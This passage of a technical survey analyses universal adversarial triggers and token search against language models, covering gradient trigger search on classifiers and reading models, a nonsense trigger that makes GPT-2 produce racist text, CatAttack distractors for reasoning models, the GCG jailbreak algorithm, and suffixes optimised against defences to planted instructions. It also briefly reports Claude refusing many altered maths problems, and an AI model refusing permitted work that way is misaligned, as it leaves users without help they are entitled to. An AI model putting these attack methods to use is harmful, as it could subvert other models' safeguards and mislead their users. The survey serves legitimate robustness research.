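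An attacker who wants a trigger to transfer to other models can average the gradients of several models, so that the search doesn't depend on the quirks of one. The method needs adjusting for models without a fixed embedding for each word. ELMo, for example, computes a word's embedding from its context, so the search chooses characters instead of words. If a model splits words into pieces, the attacker has to tokenize the trigger again after each replacement, but Wallace and colleagues found that this rarely caused problems in triggers of three to six tokens.

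They also tried projected gradient descent, which moves an embedding a small step against the gradient and then rounds it to the nearest real word. This converged more slowly, so they dropped it. Rounding favours words close to the current one, whereas HotFlip's formula can pick a word from anywhere in the vocabulary. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a small project that builds on the same code, compares the two approaches on positive film reviews. A nearest-neighbour method of this kind reduced accuracy from 91.0% to 68.0%, while HotFlip reduced it to 8.6%.

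### Results on classifiers

Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on the development set and measured their effect on the test set, so the results show how well a trigger works on new texts. For sentiment, they used SST and excluded a published list of sentiment words, because otherwise the search could have put "amazing" in front of negative reviews. The three-word trigger for positive reviews was "zoning tapping fiennes". The trigger for negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky", reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 23.6%. Against a classifier with ELMo embeddings, a single four-character nonsense word reduced accuracy from about 90% to about 52% in both directions.

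On SNLI, the attack added one word to the start of the hypothesis. The search averaged the gradients of two models, ESIM and DA, and the triggers were then tested on a third model, which the search had not used. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, across the five best trigger words for each label.

| Correct label | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo (not used in the search) |
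|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 88.7 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| Neutral | 80.9 | 63.7 | 64.1 |
| Contradiction | 8.0 | 18.2 | 19.4 |

The word "nobody" made DA classify 99.43% of the entailments as contradictions. Contradictions were much harder to attack because of how people wrote the dataset.

Later classifiers were no less vulnerable to universal triggers. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) attacked DistilBERT. Five-token triggers cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 2.4% on positive reviews and from 92.4% to 10% on negative ones. Ten-token triggers cut it to 0.4% on positive reviews and 1.6% on negative ones.

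An attacker doesn't need real texts to find a trigger. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) used the gradient to generate artificial texts that the classifier assigned to a class with high confidence. For the positive class, these were strings of words such as "captivating", "artistry" and "passion". A trigger found using 300 of these texts reduced accuracy on positive SST reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, the same reduction as a trigger found using real reviews.

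### Results on reading comprehension

On SQuAD, the attacker adds the trigger to the passage to make the model return a wrong answer chosen in advance. Wallace and colleagues set one target answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for "where" questions and "january 2014" for "when" questions. The trigger contains the target, and the attacker searches for the words to put around it. The attack succeeds only if the model returns exactly the target.

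Wallace and colleagues first searched for triggers against BiDAF, a fairly simple reading model. The triggers succeeded on 31.6% of "why" questions, 48.3% of "who" questions, 44.0% of "when" questions and 46.7% of "where" questions. They then repeated the search using two copies of BiDAF trained with different random seeds, and tried the new triggers on three other models: QANet, which has a different architecture, one version of BiDAF with ELMo embeddings, and another with character-level input. The table gives in brackets the success rate when the attacker adds only the target answer.

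| Question type | BiDAF | QANet | ELMo version | Character version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why (155 questions) | 31.6% (0.6%) | 14.2% (3.2%) | 49.7% (12.9%) | 20.6% (0.0%) |
| Who (1,109) | 34.4% (13.8%) | 28.9% (14.5%) | 7.3% (1.0%) | 33.5% (10.4%) |
| When (713) | 39.4% (28.6%) | 25.1% (19.2%) | 24.8% (26.5%) | 18.4% (7.7%) |
| Where (478) | 42.9% (16.9%) | 14.4% (5.4%) | 30.7% (0.6%) | 8.4% (0.2%) |

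The surrounding words usually made a large difference, but they mattered less for "when" questions. A date alone fooled BiDAF more than a quarter of the time, and on the ELMo version it worked slightly better than the full trigger. So some of the apparent transfer would have happened without any search.

Using two copies of BiDAF usually helped the triggers transfer. For "why" questions, the search returned the same trigger as before. For the other three question types, the success rate on the three new models rose in seven cases and fell in two.

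In the best-known result from this experiment, a trigger made the ELMo model give the target answer, a violent phrase, to 72% of "why" questions. Wallace and colleagues found this trigger by deleting words from the original one and querying the ELMo model to see which shortened version worked best. Without this step, the rate was 49.7%. The 72% rate therefore applies to an attacker who can query the model, and it was measured on only 155 questions.

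Most of the triggers also worked best in the position the search had chosen them for. Moving them from the start of the passage to the end reduced their success rate against BiDAF from 34.4% to 13.5% on "who" questions, and from 39.4% to 13.9% on "when" questions. The success rate of the "why" trigger instead rose from 31.6% to 37.4%.

### Results on generated text

A language model continues whatever the user has written, so no trigger can make it produce one exact sentence every time. Wallace and colleagues therefore looked for a trigger that would make it produce racist text in general. They wrote thirty racist statements and searched for six tokens that made the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, more likely to produce them. They left users' texts out of the search because including them made little difference.

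The resulting trigger is mostly nonsense. When Wallace and colleagues used it as the prompt and labelled 100 outputs by hand, 63% contained explicitly racist statements. When the prompt was only the trigger's one meaningful word, 2% did. The full trigger produced such statements 58% of the time in a version of GPT-2 about three times as large. The percentages reported for the smaller model's four categories of output add up to 110%, although each output should have only one label, so the 63% may be slightly off.

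Subhash and colleagues found that the trigger also worked unchanged on OPT-350M, a model from Meta. But triggers for narrower subjects were less reliable. One meant to produce arguments against vaccination sometimes led GPT-2 to write in favour of it.

### Triggers that read more naturally

A filter can easily catch a phrase like "zoning tapping fiennes". Song and colleagues point out that its words appear 14 times on average in the SST training data, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews. They looked for more natural triggers with an autoencoder, a network used here to turn a vector of random numbers into words. The search uses the gradient to adjust the vector instead of swapping words directly. It keeps the vector within a fixed distance of its starting point, because extreme values produce garbled text. They ran 256 searches from different starting points and picked the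 trigger with the best combination of low classifier accuracy and low GPT-2 loss.

The natural trigger "combined energy efficiency" reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 82.6% to 20.0%, while a trigger of the same length from the ordinary gradient search reduced it to 9.1%. For positive reviews, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" reduced accuracy from 89.0% to 27.0%, compared with 15.5% for an ordinary trigger of the same length. The natural triggers made for Song and colleagues' LSTM also transferred to a BERT classifier, lowering its accuracy by 14 percentage points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones.

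When crowd workers saw two triggers side by side, they chose the autoencoder's as more natural than the ordinary one 78% of the time. When they judged texts one at a time, they called 44% of those with the autoencoder's triggers natural, compared with 23% of those with ordinary triggers and 83% of unaltered texts.

Arockiaraj and colleagues used simpler tools. They kept only candidates that fitted one of several common grammatical patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun. Their version of the search maximises the classifier's loss minus a penalty for high perplexity. Their triggers reduced accuracy on positive SST reviews from 91% to 4%, and on negative reviews from 89% to 12%.

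The grammatical filter is probably the main reason these triggers are readable. The penalty is 0.00005 times the perplexity, so raising the perplexity from 100 to 1,000 increases the penalty by only 0.045, while the classifier's loss ranges from about 0 to 5. Only extremely improbable phrases, with perplexities in the tens of thousands, would receive a large penalty.

The project also put a classifier through 100 rounds of attack and retraining. Its accuracy on negative reviews under attack rose to 49%. The abstract gives the starting accuracy as 12%, but the results table gives it as 3%. Accuracy on clean reviews rose slightly.

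### Triggers that may change the correct answer

Arockiaraj and colleagues found triggers such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" for positive reviews and "wondrously radiant vitality" for negative ones. A reader could reasonably call a rave review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" mixed, or even negative, so a negative label from the classifier isn't clearly wrong. Arockiaraj and colleagues don't mention banning sentiment words, and they report no human labels for the combined texts. Better grammar makes the problem worse, because a reader can dismiss "zoning tapping fiennes" as noise but may take a fluent insult for the reviewer's own opinion.

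The 4% therefore can't be compared with the 29.1% that Wallace and colleagues obtained under their ban. The DistilBERT results are also hard to interpret, because Subhash and colleagues neither print those triggers nor mention a ban.

Banning sentiment words with a word list also misses some of them. Song and colleagues used the same list as Wallace and colleagues, and their ordinary gradient search still returned "vividly riveting soar" as a trigger for negative reviews. Singla and colleagues say they removed sentiment words, but their trigger for positive reviews is "useless endurance useless". Anyone judging a reported attack should therefore read its triggers.

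A trigger can also change the correct answer in inference tasks. Putting "nobody" in front of a hypothesis can turn it into a denial, so "contradiction" may be the right answer. Song and colleagues found that the natural trigger "he was jailed" reduced accuracy on SNLI entailments to 0.06%. But SNLI's premises are photo captions, which rarely support the claim that somebody was jailed, so the new hypothesis usually doesn't follow from the premise.

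Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, tried to measure how much of an attack's success comes from such changes. They attacked a fact-checking model that decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. One-word triggers chosen to make supported claims look refuted reduced the model's F1 score on those claims from 0.94 to 0.06. Across all six combinations of true and target label, 8 of the 18 best triggers were negations such as "nothing" and "nobody".

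Atanasova and colleagues then added a second term to the search that rewards triggers for preserving the claim's meaning, as measured by a separate similarity model. Only one of the 18 best triggers was now a negation, and the F1 score on the same supported claims fell only to 0.70. Most of the original effect disappeared, so it probably came from changes of meaning. However, the similarity model can be wrong, and it may also have ruled out some triggers that preserved the meaning.

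### How much the gradient adds

Random search is a useful check on these methods. Without using gradients, it tests many random triggers on the model and keeps the one that harms the model's performance most. Song et al. and Arockiaraj et al. both ran one. The table shows the classifier's accuracy with the best trigger from each kind of search, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Random search | Gradient search |
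|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews, three words, no ban (Arockiaraj) | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| Negative reviews, three words, no ban (Arockiaraj) | 20.3% | 9.3% |
| Positive reviews, three words, sentiment words banned (Song) | 49.2% | 18.9% |
| Negative reviews, three words, sentiment words banned (Song) | 32.8% | 9.1% |
| SNLI entailments, one word (Arockiaraj) | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| SNLI contradictions, five words (Song) | 53.4% | 13.4% |

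When sentiment words were allowed, random search almost matched gradient-based search on positive reviews, with the trigger "pointless sooooo lifeless". A film-review classifier's vocabulary contains many insults, so a search that tests enough words will soon find some. When sentiment words were banned, gradient-based search did much better than random search. The ban may not fully explain this larger advantage, because the two studies used different classifiers and Song and colleagues' random search tried only 256 triggers.

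Almost any search method succeeds on SNLI entailments, so the near-total failure there is a poor measure of the method, and contradictions are a better test. Arockiaraj and colleagues' random search, for example, found "sisters", which did nearly as well on entailments as "mars", the word chosen using the gradient.

Random words are much less effective than triggers found by search. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) tested both on BERT models that classify a text by filling in a blank. Three random words succeeded on 4.0% of AG News items, while three-word triggers found on a different model, RoBERTa, succeeded on up to 29.9%. Results for the searched triggers varied widely, with a reported spread of 34.8 percentage points.

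### Newer models

Tests on reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, also need a baseline. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) had a language model write distracting additions to mathematics problems and tested them on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model related to the intended target, DeepSeek R1. From the additions that also fooled R1, they picked three that could be added to any problem: a piece of financial advice, a fact about sleeping cats, and a question suggesting a wrong answer.

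The paper reports that the three triggers together tripled R1's error rate on 225 problems, from 1.5% to 4.5%. But the combined figure counts a problem as failed if any of the three triggers produces a wrong answer, which gives R1 three chances to fail. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single attempt, three independent attempts without any trigger would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. The results for single triggers are more informative. The suggested answer doubled R1's error rate, and the financial advice multiplied it by 1.7. The fact about cats had no effect, although the abstract says it more than doubles the chance of an error.

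Stronger evidence comes from Jev, a commercial model introduced in 2026 that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *FlipJev*, had no access to its weights, so they used an evolutionary search. The search keeps the 16 best suffixes, makes 64 new ones each round through small random edits, and scores each by the probability Jev assigns to the wrong answer, averaged over ten documents. This score is close to Wallace and colleagues' objective, but uses a probability instead of the loss. Liu and colleagues banned words related to the question so that the suffix wouldn't change the correct answer. When the question was whether a news item was about sport, for example, the suffix couldn't contain "team" or "league".

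A separate search on each of nine text datasets produced the universal suffixes. They changed Jev's correct and confident answers on 114 of 264 new documents (43%), while a neutral note changed none. Searching separately for each document succeeded on only 32% of targets. This comparison favours the universal suffixes, because the search on each dataset could use up to 50,000 queries, compared with 2,000 for a single document. However, the extra queries are needed only once, since the finished suffix can be used on another document without further searching.

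The suffixes also worked on questions Liu and colleagues had not designed them for. Each dataset had its own question, and a suffix from one dataset changed, on average, 18% of the answers on another. One suffix, found using the question of whether full-length research papers were about computer science, changed 90% to 100% of the answers on five other datasets, including one where the question was whether news items were about sport.

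## What triggers reveal about datasets and models

A universal trigger causes the same error in many different texts, so its wording can hint at how the model behaves in general. Triggers that may change the correct answer are less informative. For example, Arockiaraj and colleagues found the trigger "sucks lifeless lifeless" for positive film reviews when sentiment words were allowed. It shows at most that the classifier gives three words at the front too much weight compared with the rest of the review. The trigger "championship" is more puzzling because it changes a model's answer on nearly every SNLI entailment example.

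### Word statistics and the SNLI triggers

The SNLI triggers come largely from dataset artefacts, patterns in how a dataset was written that let a model guess the answer without doing the task. Crowd workers wrote each SNLI hypothesis to fit a given caption and label. A worker who has to contradict a caption about people playing football can simply write that the people are sleeping. If enough workers do this, a model can learn to predict contradiction from the word "sleeping" without comparing the two sentences.

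Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a word and a label go together:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The numerator is the share of hypotheses that contain the word and have the label. The denominator is the share we would expect if the word and the label were unrelated. The table uses invented counts for 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 with each label.

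| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | PMI with contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 2 | 4 | 54 | 0.99 |
| outdoors | 45 | 10 | 5 | −1.39 |
| the | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| zither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 |

"Nobody" occurs in 60 hypotheses, and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, so we would expect it in 20 contradictions by chance. It occurs in 54, which is 2.7 times as many, so its PMI is the natural logarithm of 2.7, or 0.99. "Zither" scores even higher, although it occurs in only one sentence. To keep rare words from scoring so high, Wallace and colleagues added 100 to every count before computing PMI. In the invented example, this lowers "zither" to 0.01 and "nobody" to 0.25, so "nobody" ranks above "zither".

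They then ranked every word in SNLI by its PMI with each label and looked up the trigger words. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word. All ten triggers listed for contradiction, including "sleeping", "cats" and "zombies", were above the 97th percentile. So were eight of the ten for neutral, such as "winning", "vacation" and "siblings". These neutral triggers add details, and adding such details is an easy way to write a neutral hypothesis because a photo caption rarely confirms or rules them out. However, "adoptive", another neutral trigger, was only at the 27th percentile.

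A high rank shows that triggers and artefacts coincide, but it does not show that the artefacts cause the errors. Wallace and colleagues tested this by putting some of the highest-PMI words for contradiction in front of hypotheses that the premise entailed, without using search or gradients. The DA model's accuracy on these pairs fell from 89.5% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". "Nobody", which the gradient search had found, reduced it to 0.15%, so the search added very little.

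"No" is a weak example because, like "nobody", it can turn a hypothesis into a denial. "Tv" is better evidence because putting it in front of "there are animals outdoors" breaks the grammar without denying that the animals are there.

An attacker who has SNLI's training data therefore doesn't need access to the model. The triggers probably worked so well on a third model, which the search had not used, because that model had learned from the same hypotheses. A developer who wanted to remove the weakness would have to change the data, because another network trained on it would likely pick up the same signs.

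### Why triggers rarely produce "entailment"

Triggers could make a model label entailments as contradictions, but they rarely made it wrongly label a pair as an entailment. Without a trigger, the DA model labelled 5.1% of contradictions as entailments. With each of the five best triggers for contradictions, the share fell to between 0.03% and 2.87%. Most of the errors these triggers caused were "neutral" labels.

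Wallace and colleagues suspect that this is because models also tend to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis repeats many of the premise's words. For example, all four words of the hypothesis "two dogs are running" appear in the premise "two dogs are running through a field". A fixed trigger can't increase this overlap across the dataset because every premise has different words. It usually reduces the overlap, as in "nobody two dogs are running", where only four of the five words appear in the premise.

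Their experiments don't test this explanation directly. Adding words copied from each premise would be one way to test it, though the attack would no longer be universal. If the explanation is right, false "entailment" answers should become more common.

### Question types in reading comprehension

Word statistics explain much less about SQuAD. Wallace and colleagues took the four words on each side of every correct answer and computed their PMI with the question type. "Because" had the highest PMI of the words before answers to "why" questions, and it appears in the "why" trigger. But that trigger also contains "how", which never occurs in the four words before those answers.

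They then built triggers from the statistics alone. For each question type, they picked words at random from the ten with the highest PMI, placed them around the target answer, and kept the best of 20 attempts. The table compares the success rates against BiDAF.

| Question type | Target answer alone | Best trigger from word statistics | Trigger from gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
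| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 34.4% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 39.4% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 42.9% |

The statistics account for more than half of what the surrounding words add for "who" questions, but little or nothing for the other types. Twenty random attempts is few, though, and a longer search among the same words might do better.

Question type mattered more. Wallace and colleagues cut every question to its question word, so that "when was the battle?" became "when?", and applied the triggers again. BiDAF returned the target answer to 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 96% of "why" questions. The passages often contain other names and dates, but the model always returned the one in the trigger. The triggers therefore seem to make the target look like the best answer of its type. The attack failed more than half the time with full questions, so the other words in a question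 give the model some protection.

Changing the target answer had little effect, which fits this explanation. Replacing "new york" with "los angeles" and keeping the rest of the trigger the same gave an attack success rate of 49.2% on "where" questions. Replacing "january 2014" with "april 2015" gave a rate of 45.3% on "when" questions.

The order of the words around the target also mattered, more for some question types than for others. Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words before and after the target ten times. The average success rate fell from 42.9% to 34.8% on "where" questions, from 39.4% to 21.2% on "when" questions, and from 31.6% to 1.7% on "why" questions, where even the best shuffle reached only 6.5%. Moving the whole "why" trigger to the end of the passage had made it more effective, so the order within that trigger matters much more than its place in the passage.

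Removing any word from a trigger made it less effective against BiDAF, but could make it more effective against other models. When Wallace and colleagues shortened the "where" trigger to "where new york where where where", its success rate against the version of BiDAF with ELMo embeddings rose from 30.7% to 51.3%. The deleted words were apparently fitted to quirks of the original BiDAF. The shortened trigger keeps a place name next to the question word, a combination that works on both models.

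An attacker can also build a trigger from words already found to influence a model. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) measured which words influenced a model that answers questions by choosing operations such as "next" and "min". The irrelevant word "not" could lead the model to choose "next", "last" or "min". Four meaningless phrases built from such influential words reduced its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3% when combined. Phrases built from words with little influence reduced it only to 27.1%, so the loss came mainly from the particular words rather than the extra length.

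### Explanations for language models

A language model's triggers may reflect its pretraining text. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* found triggers such as "Email Cancel Send" and "Code Videos Replay <iframe", which look like buttons and code left over from web pages. The paper concludes that they come from badly cleaned training data. This is plausible, but it is based on reading the triggers, without a count like the one for SNLI.

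Subhash and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for why the nonsense trigger makes GPT-2 produce racist text. GPT-2 represents tokens as vectors of 768 numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to lie near one another. On this account, the search finds a string of tokens that lies among racist texts, so the model continues as it would after a racist text.

To test the idea, they averaged the numbers from GPT-2's final layer over all the tokens of each text in ten groups. The groups included four variants of the trigger, the racist statements used to find it, other racist statements, and sentences on subjects such as climate change. They then used UMAP, which reduces the number of dimensions while trying to keep neighbouring points together. The triggers clustered with both groups of racist statements and, on average, remained closest to them under several distance measures and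 with up to 250 dimensions.

Triggers for two other subjects gave more mixed results. The one for arguments against vaccination lay close to texts both against and in favour of vaccination, and a trigger for the flat-Earth theory lay close to texts on both sides of that argument. GPT-2's output with these triggers was similarly mixed. A trigger's position may therefore capture its subject better than the opinion it is meant to produce.

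The evidence supports a correlation in one small model with a handful of triggers. ChatGPT wrote most of the comparison sentences, so they may differ from the racist statements in style as well as content. The result may also be circular, because GPT-2 uses its final layer to choose the next word, so any string that reliably leads to racist text is likely to produce similar numbers there. A stronger test would be to choose strings only for their closeness to the racist texts and check whether they work as triggers, as Wallace and colleagues did with high-PMI words for SNLI.

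Other experiments by Subhash and colleagues suggest that the trigger works partly through the ordinary meaning of its words. Its last word names a racial group. When the researchers tried all 24 orders of the trigger's four words, only six produced coherent racist text, and five of those six kept that word at the end. When they replaced the last word with each of 100 random English words, only five of the replacements gave offensive output.

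### Irrelevant sentences and reasoning models

The usual test for reasoning models adds an ordinary sentence instead of a string of odd tokens. Such a sentence is a good diagnostic because a person would ignore it. The best-known example is CatAttack, by Rajeev and colleagues.

Rajeev and colleagues started with 2,000 mathematics problems and kept the 1,618 that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly. GPT-4o added text before or after each problem, V3 answered, and another model compared the answer with the correct one. GPT-4o could revise its text up to 20 times. The added text led V3 to answer 574 problems incorrectly, and the stronger DeepSeek R1 also answered 114 of the altered problems incorrectly.

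The researchers then checked the successful alterations by hand. About 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning, and R1 answered about 80% of those incorrectly. If these shares apply to all 114, only about 55 were real errors. The three universal triggers came from this set.

The reported tripling of R1's error rate counts an error with any of three triggers, which gives the model three chances to fail. The same problem affects the other model tested, a smaller one trained on R1's outputs. Its error rate rose from about 2.8% to 8.0% on this measure, but three independent attempts without a trigger would give about 8.3%, or less if the errors tended to recur on the same hard problems. Individually, the financial advice multiplied this model's error rate by 1.94, and the other two triggers each multiplied it by 1.24. These increases involve few problems, and even the doubling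 of R1's error rate by the suggested answer amounts to three or four extra errors in 225 problems.

The suggested answer isn't really irrelevant, either. In one geometry problem with the correct answer 61, the added question asked whether the answer might be around 175. After reaching a contradiction, R1 wrote that the problem suggested about 175 and gave that as its answer. It used the question as a hint, which is a different error from being distracted by an unrelated fact about cats.

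The triggers may also make answers longer and therefore more expensive. With a trigger, the response was more than 1.5 times its original length in 28.0% of cases for R1, 26.4% for OpenAI's o1 and 16.8% for o3-mini. But Rajeev and colleagues don't report how often this happens when a model answers the same unaltered problem twice, so some of the increase may be ordinary variation. A larger test would be easy to run, because the released code, Collinear AI's *CatAttack*, defaults to 1,000 grade-school problems with six runs per trigger.

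In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested newer models with a proper baseline. They used meaningless made-up words instead of CatAttack's sentences, and general benchmark questions instead of mathematics alone, so the study isn't a direct replication. They put about 10,000 tokens of these words in front of each question. Each model answered every question 20 times with the added words and 20 times without them, and the researchers subtracted the change they would expect from random variation.

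They measured both the change in overall accuracy and the average size of the change per question. If accuracy falls from 90% to 40% on one question and rises from 40% to 90% on another, the overall change is zero, but the average size is 50 percentage points. The table gives results on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, with reasoning turned off. All changes are in percentage points.

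| Model | Accuracy without added words | Overall change | Average size of change | Average loss on the worst-affected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed for most models, because losses on some questions cancelled gains on others. Even ten tokens of nonsense had a measurable effect. A little reasoning helped GPT-5.4 a great deal, but raising the effort from medium to high did not further reduce the losses on its worst-affected questions.

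The affected questions also differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so a question that became harder for one model was no more likely to become harder for another. On SNLI, by contrast, one word caused the same error on nearly every input in several models. Nonsense text seems to expose instability on particular questions rather than a tendency the models share.

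### Distractors that look relevant

Irrelevant text does more harm when it looks like part of the problem. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, altered 60 graduate-level economics problems by adding a passage to each that seemed relevant but did not change the answer. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models tested, and the average dropped from 58.7% to about 46.4%. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as models that cannot reason. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not reduce the drop caused by the added passages. The models also rated the altered problems as easier than the originals.

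These passages can't be compared directly with CatAttack's sentences. The economics problems were hard even without the passages, while R1 had answered 98.5% of its problems correctly, so a distraction was less likely to change its answers. Each passage was also written for a specific problem, so the experiment doesn't show that a universal sentence would do similar harm.

Mathematics problems show a similar pattern. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on problems in Bangla with several kinds of distractor. The most harmful kind gave quantities for other people or things related to the one in the question, and produced error rates of 46% to 94%. Reasoning models did better, but they still lost 14 to 20 percentage points of accuracy and used about five times as many tokens. In an earlier experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues, summarised in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and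 Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), an irrelevant clause reduced accuracy on grade-school problems by up to 65%. They took this as evidence that the models match patterns instead of reasoning, but a model that reasons correctly can still go wrong if it first misjudges which facts matter.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) looked for the cause inside a small Qwen3 reasoning model by measuring attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. When the model answered incorrectly, far more of its strong attention went to the distractor than when it answered correctly. The distractor may have caused the error by drawing attention, or the model may have attended to it more because its reasoning had already failed. Subhash and colleagues had earlier looked for a similar pattern in DistilBERT and found no conclusive evidence that trigger words received disproportionate attention.

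Altering a problem's text reduces some models' accuracy much more than others'. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 fixed ways, without relying on distracting sentences. Most of the frontier models were largely unaffected, although Claude refused many of the altered problems. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

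Akimitsu used a language model to grade the answers, and a second grader agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample. Such checks are important because a benchmark score may partly reflect wording that the grader wrongly accepts. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) found in *AdvJudge-Zero* that short added strings can change the verdicts of automated graders too.

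## Token search on large language models

Wallace and colleagues' triggers made classifiers choose a wrong label and reading models return a wrong phrase. A large language model can write any text, so an attacker can aim for one exact string. If the target consists of the tokens t₁ to t_T and the input is x, the loss is

L = −[log p(t₁ | x) + log p(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log p(t_T | x, t₁, …, t_{T−1})]

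The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model writes the whole target. If the three tokens of a target have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the target's probability is 0.01 and the loss is 4.6. The attacker adds a few tokens, usually as a suffix to the input, and searches for the ones that give the lowest loss.

This search is best known as a way to test a model's safety training. But it works the same way for any target, and some of the most informative experiments use harmless targets, such as a single fixed word or ten random tokens.

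### From AutoPrompt to GCG

AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues published in 2020, used HotFlip's first-order estimate to find prompts that draw knowledge out of a language model. At each step it picks one position in the prompt, shortlists tokens for that position by gradient, and runs the model with each of them to get the true loss. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, extended this to all positions at once and called the result greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It repeats four steps:

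1. It runs one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient for every possible token at every position in the suffix.
2. For each position, it shortlists the k tokens with the largest estimated reduction in loss.
3. It creates B candidates. Each one changes a single token, at a random position, to a random token from that position's shortlist.
4. It runs the model on all B candidates and moves to the one with the lowest true loss.

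Common settings are a suffix of 20 tokens, k = 256 and B = 512. The shortlists then contain 5,120 swaps, and each step tests about a tenth of them, so the best swap tested is on average about the tenth best on the lists. GCG makes that swap even if it raises the loss, which can help the search escape a local minimum. The last suffix may not be the best, so experimenters usually keep the one with the lowest loss during the run.

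Like GCG, the 2019 trigger search shortlists words by gradient and rescores them exactly. But it tests every shortlisted word, working through the trigger from left to right, and can replace every word in the trigger before it computes a new gradient. With GCG's shortlists, that would take 5,120 tests per round, and the gradient used for the last position would come from a suffix that might since have changed in 19 places. GCG computes a new gradient after every change. It also follows a single suffix, whereas the trigger search can keep several candidates in a beam.

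AutoPrompt and GCG differ mainly in how they choose which position to change, but that choice greatly affects the results. In tests by Zou and colleagues, GCG made the open chat model Vicuna write an exact string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt and none for PEZ and GBDA, which adjust mixtures of tokens. AutoPrompt probably does worse than GCG because a partly optimised suffix can be improved at only a few positions, and AutoPrompt wastes the step if it picks another one.

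To find a universal suffix, GCG combines gradients and losses over several prompts or models, as the trigger search does. It starts with one prompt and adds the next once the suffix works on all the current prompts.

### How informative the gradient ranking is

The gradient takes up very little of GCG's computation. A backward pass is usually estimated to take twice as much as a forward pass, so computing the gradient takes as much as three forward passes, while testing the candidates takes 512. An attacker who has the weights therefore has little reason to leave the gradient out, even if it helps only slightly. Whether it helps matters more to an attacker without the weights, and to anyone who wants to know how much protection hiding the weights gives.

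Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, checked the ranking on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They looked for text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature, which is the same kind of search with a different score. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into many separate signals.

For 50 features, they took the prompts GCG had visited and generated 128 new one-token changes for each. Half came from GCG's shortlist, extended to the top 1,024 tokens, and half from the model's predictions of likely tokens. They then recorded the gradient rank of each change that improved the score.

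Within the shortlist, a token near the top was not much more likely to help than one near the bottom. But the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks, so the ranking still had some value for a search that keeps only the best candidate.

When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, the ranking was more informative, and better-ranked tokens gave more improvements. The two results are compatible because the top 1,024 tokens are only 0.4% of Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000. The gradient can rule out many useless tokens without being able to order the few that remain. It also makes systematic mistakes. Some of the helpful tokens that the model proposed were at the very bottom of the gradient ranking, and most of these were punctuation and formatting.

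The starting point and chance also affected the result. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same prompt, on a set weighted towards difficult features, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the highest activation known from ordinary text. In 62% of cases, starting from model-written text gave a better result than starting from random tokens. Comparing two optimisers therefore requires repeated runs from the same starting points.

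### Replacing the gradient with random choice

A direct test of whether the gradient helps GCG is to replace the candidates it shortlists with random ones and leave everything else unchanged. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *May I have your Attention?*, using a setting from tests of two defences that train a model to ignore instructions planted in the data it processes. The input contained a planted instruction to print one fixed word, and the search optimised a 20-token suffix to make the model print it.

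The gradient and random versions each ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, from the same random starting suffixes, on 50 examples. The difference for each example is the gradient version's lowest loss minus the random version's, so a negative value favours the gradient. With one run per example, the mean difference was 0.7 and the standard deviation 8.4. As more runs per example were averaged, up to five, the mean moved to −0.2 and the standard deviation fell to 2.5, so the large differences in single runs were mostly due to chance.

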